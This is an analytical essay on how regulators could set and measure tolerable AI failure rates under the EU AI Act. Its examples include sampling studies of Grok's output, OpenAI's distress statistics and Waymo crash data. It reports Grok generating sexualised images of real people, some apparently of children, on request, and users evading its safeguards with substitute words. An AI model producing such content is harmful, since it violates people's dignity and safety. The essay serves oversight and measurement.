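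The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

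The delay was one reason for Regulation 2026/1744, the amending law that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The standard prEN 18228 is due to be published on 30 March 2027. That leaves eight months before the first of those dates for the Commission to review it and for providers to set criteria, run tests and fix any problems they find.

The review may be substantive. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A standard that lets each provider choose its own tolerable failure rate fits poorly with the requirement to avoid arbitrary choices. The requirement for reproducible tests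 needs some interpretation for generative AI, because two honest testers who sample the same model will get different answers and often different failure counts. They can roughly reproduce each other's confidence intervals, but only if the standard specifies how they choose the inputs and who labels the outputs.

### Who should choose the tolerable rate

A provider that sets its own limit on harm has a reason to choose a lenient one, because it pays for extra safety while other people bear most of the harm. It can also choose the metric that makes its system look best. There are still decent reasons to leave these choices to providers. They know their systems best, and a single limit for all systems would be arbitrary, since a triage chatbot and a program that ranks job applicants cause different harms.

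A standards committee could set limits for each type of use, but the Commission does not regard this as its own job. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus, and said it had no power over a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it left the option open in case the finished standards are inadequate.

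*Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) argues that the technology industry dominates the work of the committee, JTC 21. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders can't verify either account, because the membership list omits the experts' employers. A headcount also wouldn't show which members have time to attend every meeting and write the drafts. However, an organisation that represents small businesses, rather than a large technology company, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228.

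Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for the committee's minutes, working documents and affiliations to be made public. The Commission replied that drafts are not yet law and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU's top court had ordered access to finished standards but had not ruled on the preparatory papers. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November. Lawmakers may soon be able to change the rules themselves, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

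Greater openness would help people see why JTC 21 left out tolerable rates, but not what those rates are, because each provider records its own in a risk management file that the Act does not require it to publish. Anyone who wants public scrutiny of the rates should also ask for them to be published.

### What "acceptable" could mean

Legal scholars disagree about how far a provider must reduce a risk before it becomes acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal required reduction "as far as possible". The final text requires reduction "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and adds the test of acceptability. Some scholars infer that lawmakers dropped the strictest duty and allowed costs to be weighed, though neither phrase mentions costs.

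*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets Article 9(5) as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from industrial safety. A provider must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk is still unacceptable after the best available measures, the provider should not release the system. The paper combines this principle with proportionality, which calls for stricter controls on more serious or less certain risks. Others prefer an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a provider takes each measure whose benefit exceeds its cost.

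Suppose a triage chatbot serves a million patients a year and wrongly tells ten of them to wait, with serious consequences. An extra safeguard would prevent five of these cases and cost €2 million a year. If preventing one case is worth €300,000, the benefit is €1.5 million a year. Under a cost-benefit test, the provider may leave the safeguard out. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the provider must add it, because €2 million is not grossly more than €1.5 million. A duty to do whatever is technically feasible would require the safeguard even at €20 million.

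Scholars also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can justify a higher risk. EU law on medical devices expressly requires benefits to be weighed against risks, and the AI Act has no equivalent wording. Some conclude that a provider may not justify a missed heart attack by citing the thousands of patients who got care sooner. Others argue that it makes little sense to ignore benefits entirely when one of the Act's stated aims is to support innovation.

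A provider can use these principles to decide when it may stop improving a system. They do not supply the number that Article 9(8) requires it to set before testing, because engineers often learn what is practicable only by trying. What is practicable also changes over time. A failure rate that is as low as practicable this year may be too high next year if a better filter then costs half as much. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* expects standards bodies and regulators to set acceptable levels gradually, but prEN 18228 does not set any.

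### A proposal for an official limit

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set a tolerable failure rate and an input domain, meaning the range of variations in wording, format or sensor noise that a certificate covers. They compare the tolerable rate to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then runs a statistical test and receives a certificate if the upper bound on the system's failure rate does not exceed the tolerable rate. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test to confirm or refute the certificate.

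The test relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, designed for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Given an image of a pedestrian, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise, and records the classifier's confidence in the most likely wrong category for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong category's score crosses a chosen danger level. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error.

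Hoeffding's inequality applies to n independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1. The chance that their true average exceeds the measured average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α, the accepted chance of error, gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl use a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence as their example. They note that the inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Even if every measurement came out at zero, the margin t could be no larger than the limit itself, so n = 4.605 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million measurements a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure test needs far fewer trials for the same limit:

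| Limit | Zero-failure test, 99% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | about 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | about 230 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The inequality requires so many measurements because it covers the case where they vary as widely as possible between 0 and 1, whereas measurements of rare failures hardly vary. Hoeffding also proved a sharper version, which needs only about 4.6 billion measurements when all of them are practically zero. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the usual version is very conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough. Even 4.6 billion measurements are too many for a chatbot if people have to label the answers.

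### The bell curve and its tail

RoMA can report tiny probabilities from small samples because it extrapolates. On a bell curve, a value at least six standard deviations above the average occurs about once in a billion times. If the danger level is that far above the average score of 1,000 altered images, RoMA reports a failure probability of about one in a billion, even though none of those images produced a failure.

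This is sound only if the curve still holds far beyond the data. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 triggers a quite different fault, and the scores from the other 9,999 form a perfect bell curve. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it does, the scores will probably pass the check for a bell curve, and the reported probability will be too low by a factor of 100,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

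When researchers tested language models by changing random characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the method's check for a bell curve, even after the transformation. Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is possible without the bell curve, but reply that the estimates were accurate anyway. In two cases, RoMA put the share of harmless alterations at 94.44% and 93.94%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61% and 93.84%. That accuracy is impressive for failures that occur about 6% of the time, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

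When input variations do not produce a bell curve, Levy and Perl offer two options. The developer can narrow the input domain to variations that do, for instance by replacing words with similar words instead of changing letters, and declare the rest uncertified. Or it can check every possible input exactly, which Levy and Perl call intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Narrowing the domain would miss chatbot A's failure on one misspelt brand name. It would also weaken the scheme's best feature, which is that the authority is supposed to fix the input domain publicly before the test, according to what users will do. The domain would instead depend partly on the mathematics of the test.

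The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes free text instead of giving a confidence score for each category in a fixed list. A tester could apply the method to a judge that scores the chatbot's answers as harmful or harmless, but the certificate would then depend on the judge's errors too.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They call the example a proof of concept. It includes no measured failure rate, sample size or certified system, and they say a test on a real system is an immediate priority.

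The units in the example also don't match. The limit is per hour of operation, but RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one misclassified image were enough to cause a failure and the errors were independent, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. A real brake would probably compare several images before acting, which would relax the limit by an amount that depends on whether the same glare affects all of them.

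A more serious gap is that the procedure starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear conditions, the images with the overlooked pedestrians never enter the test, and the certificate covers only the other 999. The certificate measures how well correct answers withstand disturbance and does not measure the failure rate on the road. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, unfair treatment and situations unlike those in the test.

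In their view, such limits define where the framework applies but do not undermine it as a whole. That is fair for the first stage, which does not depend on RoMA. An authority could publish a limit of 1 in 10,000 replies for a particular harm, describe the mix of inputs and require 46,050 harmless replies, or a larger test that allows a few failures. Such a test does not assume that results follow a bell curve, and it works on any chatbot whose outputs a judge can label. It would not establish a rate as low as one in a billion, but aviation doesn't use testing to establish that figure for software either.

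Levy and Perl propose setting the limits through public deliberation and having bodies such as ISO turn them into standards. They admit that many uses of AI have no accident record to start from and no existing consensus. They would also require a new certificate after every material update. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications, so a provider that changes its model often would need a test that is practical to repeat.

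### General-purpose models and the United Kingdom

Most people who ask a chatbot about painkillers use a general one, which the high-risk rules usually don't cover. Whether the rules apply depends on the purpose the provider intends, including what it promises in its advertising. They cover a company that sells a chatbot for emergency triage, but generally not one whose users happen to ask about chest pain.

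The Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. The Code focuses on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Companies that follow it are expected to decide in advance which risks they will accept, evaluate their models rigorously and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. This is stricter than self-assessment by a maker of recruitment software, but in both cases the company sets the level of acceptable risk.

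The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models. Occasional bad advice about medicines therefore tends to be covered by neither set of rules. It is too ordinary to be one of the Code's main concerns, and it comes from a product that nobody sold as a medical one.

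In the United Kingdom, which has no general AI statute, MPs have sought tests for chatbots before release. A law requiring such tests could avoid the gap by covering chatbots according to how people use them. It would still need to specify the harms to test for, a tolerable rate for each, a realistic mix of inputs and a confidence level, or give a regulator the power to set them. Otherwise a provider could comply by collecting a few dozen harmless answers.

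## Evidence from systems in use

Tests before release depend on a guess about what users will send. Once a service is running, investigators can count its real outputs. They can calculate a failure rate from a random sample because they know how many outputs it represents. Statistics on users show how many people are in a dangerous situation, such as a suicidal crisis, but not how the model answered them. Incident reports describe particular harms, often in useful detail, but omit the uses that went well, so they can't give a failure rate on their own.

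### Sampling Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photo. In late December 2025, X released a new image-editing feature, and users flooded Grok with requests to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them without the company's help.

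The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over 11 days from 29 December. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them (65%) were sexualised, including 101 (0.5%) that probably showed children. CCDH applied these shares to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

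The sample can't support such exact totals. For 101 cases in 20,000, the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.41% to 0.61%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. That is still precise enough for most decisions, but a sample of 1,000 would have contained about five such images, giving an interval of about 7,500 to 54,000.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any errors made by the AI tool CCDH used to label the images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition of "sexualized" covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so its figures don't separate altered photos of real people from images of invented people.

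*Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the website Creati.ai, puts the tool's F1 score for sexualised images at 95%. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases the tool finds. It is reassuring for a category that makes up 65% of the sample, but much less so for one that makes up 0.5%. If the tool had wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other images as a sexualised child, about 50 of the 101 cases would be false. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. If reviewers checked all 101 images, they would have caught most false alarms, but not the cases the tool missed.

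X and xAI did not respond when the New York Times asked for comment. xAI sent the news agency AFP an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The email did not dispute any particular figure. A week earlier, X had declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. CCDH's estimate implies that about one image in every 200 was of this kind.

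### Why other samples gave different answers

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 images, posted between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model labelled them, and Bouchaud then checked by hand those that seemed to show anyone aged 18 or under. This left 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15%, with a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.21%. The interval lies well below CCDH's, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two samples covered different days, defined the category differently and used different labelling methods, and together these differences affected the results more than the size of either sample did.

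*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a New York Times analysis of 525,000 images. X then limited Grok's image feature to paying users and later blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothes. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of images with minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Repeated sampling can therefore show whether a repair has worked. However, Grok's separate app and website still produced more explicit images in private, where outsiders could not sample them.

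| Study | Period in 2025–26 | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
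| Delft University of Technology | 19 February to 27 March | Intimate images of a real person, made on request | 3.05% of image conversations |

The Delft study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), is the most careful of the five about what it counts. It collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to request an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, and the other 42% were false alarms. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person shown and may have consented. Excluding those, the confirmed cases make up 2.94% of the conversations analysed.

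A check of 200 conversations is too small to establish that Qwen3.5 missed few cases, as the researchers believe. Qwen3.5 found about 98% of the cases in that check, but half of the 200 were conversations it had flagged, whereas flagged conversations made up only 5% of the whole set. The 98% figure means that it missed roughly one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases, and the true share of conversations that were cases would be about 4%. However, one missed case in 100 is compatible with anything from about ten missed cases to 2,600 across all the unflagged conversations.

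Another 1,436 conversations were left out because their images were no longer available, which adds to the uncertainty. Moderators may have removed some of those images because they were harmful. If all the missing images were harmful, the share would rise from about 3% to 5.8%.

The choice of unit also matters, because the 1,526 confirmed cases make up only about one in 1,300 of the conversations collected. They came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. A provider could have prevented many of these images by suspending a few accounts, which would reduce the failure rate without making the model safer.

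### Users in distress and answers that fall short

Outside researchers cannot see private conversations, so the public depends on what providers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains two sets of figures that readers can easily confuse. One set estimates how many users show signs of distress. The other gives the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards for intended behavior in tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per category.

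| Sign of distress | Users in a given week | Messages | Responses as intended in hard tests (previous model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 92% (27%) |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 91% (77%) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 97% (50%) |

The middle columns count people and messages, not harmful answers. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people a week who showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have received harmful answers and others helpful ones. A rise in that number could mean that ChatGPT was worsening people's mental health, or that more people in crisis had started to confide in it.

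Regulators cannot estimate daily harm by multiplying OpenAI's usage figures by its test error rates. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and a 9% error rate would give about 112,000 inadequate responses a day. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A response can also fall short of what OpenAI wants without harming anyone. Clinicians often disagreed about what counts as a good response, reaching the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases.

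OpenAI measured responses in real traffic. It estimates that an update led to a 65% reduction in the share of responses that fell short in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it doesn't give the starting rate, and a fall from 20% to 7% is the same reduction as a fall from 2% to 0.7%. A regulator would need the rates before and after the update, the number of responses that people checked and a confidence interval.

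Even the estimates of distress are uncertain. OpenAI says that finding enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve. Williams and colleagues published rates per 100,000 in 2026 that are closer to what a regulator needs, because they measure undesirable replies instead of vulnerable users.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

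Driverless cars have a longer record of public measurement than chatbots, and distance gives them a natural measure of exposure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The formula for a zero-failure test gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

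n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If that rate matched human drivers', this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods they used.

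Robotaxis have since covered much of the distance while carrying paying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

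| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Even three serious crashes are enough for a useful conclusion. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the estimate for human drivers is right. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles.

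The company did its own analysis, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Some of its choices are debatable. It raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, and it compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones. It also pools results from every version of its software, which could hide a recent deterioration. Most importantly for what happened next, the comparison covers only ordinary streets, not freeways.

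### A good average and a repeated fault

In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides because its cars had driven into sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that federal records list 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, on 2 July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo then resumed freeway service, beginning in Phoenix.

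The fault recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On another freeway, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed to repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in other states too.

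Two more recalls followed within days, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final repair for the closed-lane problem in late November.

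None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because that comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes that injure someone. Including freeways would barely have changed the average. Suppose the cars meet a closed lane once in 100,000 miles, enter one in 50 of those lanes, and injure someone in one of every 50 entries. They would then cause one injury per 250 million miles, or 0.004 per million, compared with Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million. But each time a car reached a closure, the road workers there would face a one in 50 chance of it entering their lane.

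California's regulator acted on the specific fault without waiting for an injury or calculating a rate per mile, and its order didn't restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets. The recalls also concerned particular defects, in keeping with the General Motors test. It makes sense to use both kinds of evidence, because the average helps an authority decide whether the public is better off with the service at all, while a repeated fault shows which part of it to restrict. An authority could similarly require chatbot A's provider to block answers about the misspelt medicine until it fixed the fault, however good the chatbot's other answers were.

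### Reports without a denominator

Companies reported 927 driverless-car crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, according to a document from the California State Assembly. That count means little without the distance driven and the severity of the crashes. Companies must report even minor contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report about 60% of their crashes that damage only property. The count will also grow as fleets expand, even if the cars become safer.

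AI incidents have no common unit. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, treats about three million images as one incident, while another entry might concern a single wrong answer. The entry's AI-written summary also calls all the images non-consensual, although CCDH never estimated how many were. Counting entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous would therefore mostly measure how journalists and database editors group events.

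Reports are much better at showing how a failure happens than how often it happens. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit that examined only 43 Grok incidents but identified the substitute words users chose to get past the model's safeguards. A random sample might contain few examples of each word, and a provider can block a word without knowing how often people use it. Drug regulators also use reports mainly to decide what to investigate.

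The AI Act relies on both monitoring and incident reports. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. They must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The data may come from deployers (organisations that use the system) or from other sources. A provider could measure a failure rate as part of this monitoring, but the Article does not require it to do so, to sample at random or to publish the results.

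Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

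A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule is valuable for AI because a routine update could otherwise erase the evidence.

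Dangerous answers that injure nobody usually fall outside Article 73, so the authority cannot count them from incident reports. It also cannot compare systems by the number of reports alone, because ten reports about a triage chatbot with 100,000 patients imply a higher rate than 40 reports about one with 2 million. The authority would have to combine the reports with usage figures, which a good monitoring plan under Article 72 would include.

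Both Articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover Grok's images or most of ChatGPT's conversations with people in crisis. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't require them to report a failure rate either.

### A sampling scheme that a regulator could order

A regulator could obtain a failure rate by ordering a provider to sample its own live traffic. The provider would list every output from a given month by identification number, including outputs from its app, its website and its business customers. After the month ended, the regulator would publish a random number, and a rule fixed in advance would determine which outputs to examine. The provider could not pick flattering examples, and nobody could have given the sampled outputs special treatment, because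 they were produced before the draw. Each output should come with the earlier part of its conversation, since a request that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context.

A simple random draw wastes most of its effort when the harm is rare. At OpenAI's published rate, 20,000 random messages would include only about ten with signs of suicidal thoughts, far too few to show how well ChatGPT answers them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and taking more from the groups where failures are likely. The tester then weights each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs:

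estimated failure rate = sum over groups of (group's share of outputs × failure rate in the group's sample)

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 million outputs a month, and a filter flags 0.1% of them as possibly dangerous advice about doses. 5% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and so is one in 100,000 of the rest. The true rate of harmful outputs is then about 6 per 100,000. The regulator can afford to label 20,000 outputs.

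Suppose about 5 in every 100,000 outputs are harmful and a regulator can review 20,000. In a simple random sample, it should expect to find about one harmful output, which would give a 95% lower bound of 0.3 per 100,000 and an upper bound of 24. If it instead reviews 5,000 outputs flagged by a filter and 15,000 unflagged ones, it should find about 250 harmful outputs, nearly all of them flagged. The lower bound would rise to about 4.5 per 100,000, enough to show that the provider had exceeded a limit of one per 100,000. But the upper bound would stay at about 25, because even if none of the 15,000 unflagged outputs were harmful, the rate among all unflagged outputs could still be as high as 20 per 100,000. Oversampling flagged outputs is therefore much better for showing that a service is too dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

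Labellers should not know an output's stratum, whether the filter flagged it or which version of the model produced it. Otherwise they may look harder for harm in the flagged outputs. Two people should label each output independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the organisers should mix in outputs whose correct label they already know, to measure the labellers' errors. Double labelling exposes more people to any disturbing material. To limit this exposure, Fontana and colleagues used three annotators for their check of 200 conversations but only one for the 2,643 flagged ones. Many countries would also require a specially authorised body to label sexual images of children.

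Privacy is a more serious objection to sampling chatbot conversations than to sampling Grok's public posts. Most of the 20,000 conversations would come from people who had done nothing wrong, and some would include medical details or confessions. The provider could remove names and addresses, and the labellers could work on a secure system that prevents copying. The regulator would receive only the labels and totals, unless it needed to examine a disputed case. But removing details can hide the harm. If the provider deletes a child's age, for example, the labellers may not recognise that a dose safe for an adult is dangerous for that child. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so the published rate would have to be accompanied by the share of traffic that the sample left out.

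Cost is a smaller obstacle. If two people each spend two minutes on every output, labelling 20,000 outputs takes about 1,330 hours. That costs roughly €67,000 a round at €50 an hour, or €200,000 if the labels require doctors at €150 an hour. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily pay this every quarter. A small provider might not be able to, and a regulator could let it sample fewer outputs and accept a wider interval.

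## Complaints that cannot be reproduced

A random sample of live traffic can give a failure rate for a whole service, but someone who complains about a chatbot wants a decision about one answer. If the harmful answer is rare, asking the chatbot the same question again will usually not reproduce it, even when the complaint is true.

### What a retest proves

Suppose an input produces the harmful answer with probability p each time it is sent. An investigator who sends it n times has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing that answer at least once. If p is 1 in 10,000, sending the input 100 times gives about a 1% chance, and the investigator would need to send it about 30,000 times for a 95% chance.

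A likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change the investigator's mind. It divides the probability of the result if the complaint is true by its probability if the complaint is false. Suppose that a false complaint means the model never gives the answer. Retries without the harmful answer are then certain if the complaint is false, and have probability (1 − p)ⁿ if it is true, so

likelihood ratio = (1 − p)ⁿ

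The investigator multiplies the odds that the complaint is true by this number. A ratio close to 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

| Per-prompt probability | Chance that 100 retries reproduce the answer | Likelihood ratio if they don't | Retries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 | 2,995 |
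| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 29,956 |

Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that a complainant is telling the truth. Suppose also that, if the complaint is true, the model gives the reported answer once in 10,000 tries. Then 100 retries without that answer lower the investigator's confidence only to 79.8%, while 30,000 lower it to 17%. But the investigator doesn't know the rate, and if it is really one in a million, even 30,000 retries without the answer lower the 80% only to 79.5%. A failed retest is strong evidence against a complaint only if the answer would have to be fairly common for the complaint to be true. Chatbot A's misspelt brand name meets that condition, so a single retry would be enough.

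A successful retest proves that the model can give the answer, but investigators also need to know the number of attempts to estimate how common the answer is. If one model gives the answer on average once in 100 attempts and another once in 10,000, a single attempt is 100 times as likely to produce it with the first model. If the investigator knows only that the answer appeared at least once in 10,000 attempts, that result is just 1.6 times as likely with the first model, because the second has a 63% chance of producing it too. If the answer appeared exactly once in 10,000 attempts, the first model is practically ruled out.

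### What else changes before the retest

These calculations assume that the investigator tests the system the complainant used. Several things may have changed in the meantime:

- The provider may have replaced the model or added a filter.
- It may have edited the system instructions, the hidden text that it places before every conversation.
- The complainant may have written something earlier in the conversation that affected the answer.
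- Some chatbots store facts about a user from past conversations and use them in later ones.
- A chatbot that searches the web may find different pages, or the same pages with different text.
- The answer can vary with the load on the server, even at temperature zero.

If c is the chance that one of these changes has removed the harmful answer altogether, the likelihood ratio for clean retries becomes

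c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

When c is 50%, the ratio can never fall below 0.5, so clean retries can at most halve the odds that the complaint is true, no matter how many the investigator makes.

### Records that would settle a complaint

The provider's record of the conversation can show, without a retest, what the chatbot answered. To find out why it gave that answer, an investigator also needs the model version, the system instructions, the stored memories, the sampling settings and the text of any web pages the model received. A page's address is not enough, because the owner may have edited the page since.

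If the provider has kept the old model's weights, it can also measure how unlikely the answer was by running the saved conversation through the model and recording the probability of each token. Suppose an answer about painkillers was correct until it named the dose, and the token for the dangerous number had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The investigator then knows, without 10,000 retries, that the model would rarely produce this number after those words. Other wordings could be equally harmful, so the total probability of a dangerous answer may be higher.

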